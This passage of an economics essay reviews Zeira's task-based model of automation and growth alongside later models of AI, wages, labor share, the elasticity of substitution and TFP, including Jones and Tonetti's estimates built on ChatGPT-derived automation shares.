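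Neither study settles whether high wages explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that high wages and cheap coal together explain it. British labor was expensive relative to capital and energy, so machines that saved labor by using more capital and energy were worth inventing in Britain but not elsewhere. In a separate paper on the spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, he estimated that the annual return on buying one was 38 percent in England, 2.5 percent in France and negative in India. His argument is very close to Zeira's comparison of $w$ with $R$, but it also includes energy prices.

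Other historians dispute Allen's wage estimates. Judy Stephenson (2018) found that the standard figures for London building workers record what contractors charged their clients, and that the workers received perhaps 20 to 30 percent less. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider (2019) found that the women and children who spun by hand earned little, and that their pay did not rise substantially before the jenny arrived. They concluded that spinning must have been mechanized for some reason other than high wages. Allen defended his estimates in a reply the following year.

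Low pay in spinning is a serious problem for the claim that high wages led to mechanization, but less of a problem for Zeira's equations. His producers compare the cost of a machine with $w\,l(i)$, the wage multiplied by the labor that a unit of the task requires. Humphries and Schneider describe hand spinning as slow as well as badly paid, so $l(i)$ was large, and yarn could be expensive even though spinners earned little. A machine could then pay for itself even at a low wage. On that reading, spinning was among the first tasks to be mechanized because it took so many hours, and the general level of British wages is a smaller part of the explanation.

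## How do later models of automation and AI relate to it?

Economists who model AI and growth often start from Zeira's work, but usually from his 1998 paper rather than "Machines as Engines of Growth." Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, trace task-based growth models back to the 1998 paper. When Nakamura and Zeira survey the field, they too go directly from that paper to other people's work.

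The IDEAS citation list for Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* has only about thirty works. Hernando Zuleta, who studies how labor's share of income changes, wrote or co-wrote about a third of them. The list also includes three well-known models of automation: Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), Pietro Peretto and John Seater's *Factor-Eliminating Technical Change* (2013), and two papers by Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik. In all three, growth depends on research that firms pay for, which Zeira's basic model deliberately leaves out, and a citation alone doesn't show how much a later model is based on his.

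Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura (2023) present the model closest to Zeira's, though they do not cite his 2006 paper. In *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model*, they add tasks to Solow's model and find that growth can continue without technical progress, because producers keep automating and output becomes nearly proportional to capital. They call this their most important contribution. Zeira had already reached the same result in 2006, using a model in which people plan their saving instead of Solow's fixed saving rate.

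Many more models therefore resemble the 2006 paper's model than are known to build on it. The similar models still help in evaluating it, because they change its assumptions in ways that can be measured with the worked example.

### New tasks

The list of tasks is fixed in the 2006 model. Nakamura and Zeira let it grow, reasoning that people must build and maintain the new machines. In their model, workers do each new task until a machine takes it over, and those who lose their jobs to a machine spend one period looking for another job. Nakamura and Zeira conclude that unemployment from automation tends to zero.

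Ever more expensive machines are worth adopting only if wages are high enough. Wages can be that high only if workers are spread over many tasks, so new tasks have to appear faster than machines take over old ones. Machines then take over a smaller and smaller fraction of workers' tasks in each period, and fewer people lose their jobs.

In the 2018 version, Nakamura and Zeira get this result by assuming that the labor share stays above some positive level forever. They defend the assumption by noting that the share has historically been fairly stable and remains far from zero despite its recent decline. But their equations imply that the percentage of workers who lose their jobs to machines in a period can be at most roughly the percentage by which the labor share falls in that period. If the labor share levels off, these job losses must fade away. If it shrinks by 5 percent every period,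 up to 5 percent of workers could lose their jobs to machines every period, indefinitely. The result is not evidence against the common worry that AI will push the labor share toward zero, because it assumes that this won't happen.

Nakamura and Zeira's model also requires tasks to be good substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Zeira's 2006 model has $\sigma = 1$, and the new-task model requires $\sigma$ above 1, because otherwise producers would not adopt the new tasks. Jones and Tonetti think $\sigma$ is well below 1 and point out that adding tasks could then reduce output. They treat an invention as a new way to do an old task, as when farmers went from tilling soil by hand to using an ox and then a satellite-guided tractor.

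Acemoglu and Restrepo's model also includes new tasks, but these replace old ones, so the total number of tasks stays the same. Nakamura and Zeira say that losing old tasks in this way does not fit their own restrictions, and that this is why their conclusions about unemployment differ from Acemoglu and Restrepo's.

### Machines for every task

Zeira assumes that machine costs rise without limit toward the hardest tasks. AI might make that assumption false. Suppose, in the worked example with $a = 20$, that no machine costs more than 10 units of capital, which makes the hardest tenth of tasks cheaper to mechanize. The average cost $b$ then falls from about 2.72 to 2.46, and long-run growth rises from 2.0 to 2.4 percent a year.

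The wage rises as before until it reaches about 81. At that point a machine can do any remaining task for the same cost as a worker, so the wage permanently stops rising while output keeps growing. Without the limit, the wage would rise to about 743 over roughly the next two centuries.

The highest possible wage is the cost of the most expensive machine multiplied by the lowest return on capital, here 10 times 8.1, or 81. Making only the hardest tasks cheaper to mechanize therefore lowers the highest possible wage. If the most expensive machine costs 5 instead of 10, growth rises to 2.7 percent a year but the wage stops at about 45. If the cost of every machine is halved instead, the return doubles and growth rises to about 4.8 percent a year, but the wage still stops at 81. Ikeshita and colleagues prove a similar result. In their model, the wage approaches an upper limit that depends only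 on how productive workers are at the task where they have the greatest advantage over machines, so better machines do not raise it.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, derive stagnant wages without first assuming a limit on machine costs. In their model, doing a task generates data that makes machines better at it. Even tasks that machines do badly at first can become cheap to automate, so workers help train the machines that replace them. If tasks are poor enough substitutes, machines eventually take over nearly all of them, and wages rise for a while and then stagnate. If tasks are good substitutes, capital can concentrate in the few tasks with the most data, automation stays incomplete and wages grow without limit. When data from one task also helps machines with others, full automation can follow in either case. With saving added to the model, output grows explosively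 while wages still stagnate.

In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines become able to do everything people can do. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces the supply of capital.

A fall of this kind can't happen in Zeira's model, because somebody invents each machine at the moment it becomes worth buying. But a small change to the worked example produces one. In the economy where invention stops once machines do half the tasks, output per worker levels off at about 147 and the wage at about 74. If the designs for all the other machines then appear at once, producers spread their existing capital over about 79 percent of tasks. Output per worker jumps to about 210, but the wage drops to about 44 because workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Saving then resumes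 and the wage slowly recovers, but by the time it is back at 74, machines do about 89 percent of tasks. Whether a burst of automation hurts workers therefore depends partly on whether producers already wanted machines that nobody had yet invented.

### Weak links

With $\sigma = 1$, producers spend the same amount on every task, however expensive it is. If $\sigma$ is lower, they find it harder to cut back on expensive tasks and spend a larger share of their money on them. The hardest tasks then matter more for growth. The floor under the return is still productivity divided by an average machine cost, but the average becomes

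$$b_\sigma = \left(\int_0^1 m(i)^{1-\sigma}\,di\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Lasting growth requires this integral to be finite, a stricter condition than Zeira's. In the worked example, lowering $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the average cost from about 2.7 to 4. The floor falls from 7.4 to 5, and long-run growth falls from 2.0 to about 0.7 percent a year. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the average cost is about 5.6 and the floor about 3.6, which is too low to keep people saving, so growth ends. In the steeper case, where machine costs are $1/(1-i)^3$ and growth needed $a$ above 80, no level of productivity would sustain growth with $\sigma = 0.5$.

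Workers receive a larger share of this smaller output. When machines do 90 percent of tasks, labor's share is 10 percent with $\sigma = 1$ and about 19 percent with $\sigma = 0.5$.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply to AI William Baumol's idea of "cost disease", in which activities that are hard to improve take up a growing share of spending. In their view, growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." They still allow for explosive growth if AI takes over producing both goods and ideas.

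Jones and Tonetti call the hard tasks "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives computers as an example. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. The results show how much a conclusion about AI can depend on $\sigma$. Output would rise by less than a fifth with $\sigma = 0.3$ and by half with $\sigma = 0.5$, and it would be infinite with Zeira's $\sigma = 1$.

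The evidence favors a value of $\sigma$ below 1. Most estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labor are below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that $\sigma$ must be lower still, because those estimates include the effect of switching tasks from workers to machines. They also note that the share of US business income paid for computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly, as one would expect if more computing is a poor substitute for everything else. All this evidence is about past technologies, and a machine that can learn almost any job might be easier to substitute than a machine built for one.

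### Improving machines

In Zeira's model, an economy accumulates machines, but the machines don't improve. Jones and Tonetti let both machines and workers improve, at different rates in different tasks, and use US data to estimate how much each contributed to growth.

Jones and Tonetti could take output, capital, labor and income shares from official statistics, but no such statistics exist for the share of tasks that machines do. They therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far producers had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. For US private business, the estimated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. They also assume that producers tend to automate tasks that use at least as much labor as the average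 remaining one.

From these figures they infer that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at their tasks. If producers had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at the same rates, at least 87 percent of growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have disappeared, by their estimate. TFP growth is the part of output growth that more capital and labor do not account for. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered.

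The figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If producers automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the gap between machines and workers falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and freezing automation would have reduced growth very little. Jones and Tonetti report the smaller gap but give no figure for lost growth in that case. In the January version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they put the loss at "essentially all" of TFP growth and called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results.

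The loss also depends on $\sigma$. The 87 percent loss assumes $\sigma = 0.3$, and with $\sigma = 0.1$ the loss is 57 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a blog post from July 2026, gives $\sigma = 0.2$ for the version it discusses. If nothing else has changed, the loss would be between 57 and 87 percent.

In both Zeira's model and Jones and Tonetti's, growth depends on machines taking over more tasks, but for different reasons. Freezing automation ends growth in Zeira's model because additional capital becomes less and less useful, while in Jones and Tonetti's it prevents the economy from using better machines in more tasks.

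### Does TFP growth reflect rising wages?

Jones and Tonetti find that switching from a worker to a machine does not by itself raise total factor productivity (TFP). Producers switch when the two cost the same, so they gain nothing from the switch itself. TFP grows only if machines get better, workers get better, or something else raises the productivity of the whole economy.

In Zeira's basic model, TFP growth is zero however much wages rise, as in the 1998 model. This is a problem for his claim in the 2006 paper that TFP growth reflects rising wages.

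Economists can measure TFP growth by adding the growth of wages to the growth of the return on capital, with each weighted by its share of income. In Zeira's model, the weighted fall in the return exactly cancels the weighted rise in the wage. In the example with $a = 20$, as machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing 90 percent, the wage more than triples and the return falls by a third, but TFP does not change.

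Keeping capital's share fixed at 50 percent throughout that period would wrongly show that TFP had grown two and a half times, because it ignores the change in income shares. Official statistics avoid this error by updating the shares. Zeira's basic model can't account for the TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023.

Switching from a worker to a machine can raise TFP if the machine is already much cheaper than the worker when it becomes available. When inventors fall behind and then catch up all at once, the jump in output is entirely a gain in TFP, but the wage falls.

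### Automated research

Zeira allows for costly invention in one extension, but his machines never help to invent anything. In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, machines do help, because research uses the same goods as everything else, so automating production also automates research. New ideas make machines better, producers automate more tasks, and output grows, which provides more resources for research.

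Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth rises only from 2 to about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Taken literally, the equations then give infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides for a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones renamed this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" and raised growth in 2040 to 13 percent.

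Bayesian Investor considers even that too slow and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. This forecast rests on the blogger's expectation that general-purpose robots will match people at most physical work by about 2030. If the remaining weak links no longer involve human labor, a low $\sigma$ stops holding growth back in the way Jones and Tonetti describe. The post also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. This is a fair objection to using the past as a guide, though the 30 percent forecast depends on robots that do not yet exist.

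As in Zeira's model, the outcome in the very long run depends on the hardest tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, labor's share goes to zero and growth explodes. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth falls back to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume workers improve. In Zeira's model, where workers do not improve, growth would end.

Zeira's assumption is closest to the intermediate case, in which machines take over nearly all tasks but people always have some left to do. In this case, the labor share still goes to zero in Zeira's model, but it settles at about 64 percent in Jones and Tonetti's first scenario. This is because machines keep getting cheaper and, with $\sigma$ below 1, the tasks they perform take up less of total spending. The scenario produces the stable labor share Zeira wanted from his service sector, without requiring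 any work that machines can never do.

In that scenario, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years in all three cases, so growth statistics would give little early indication of which case applied.
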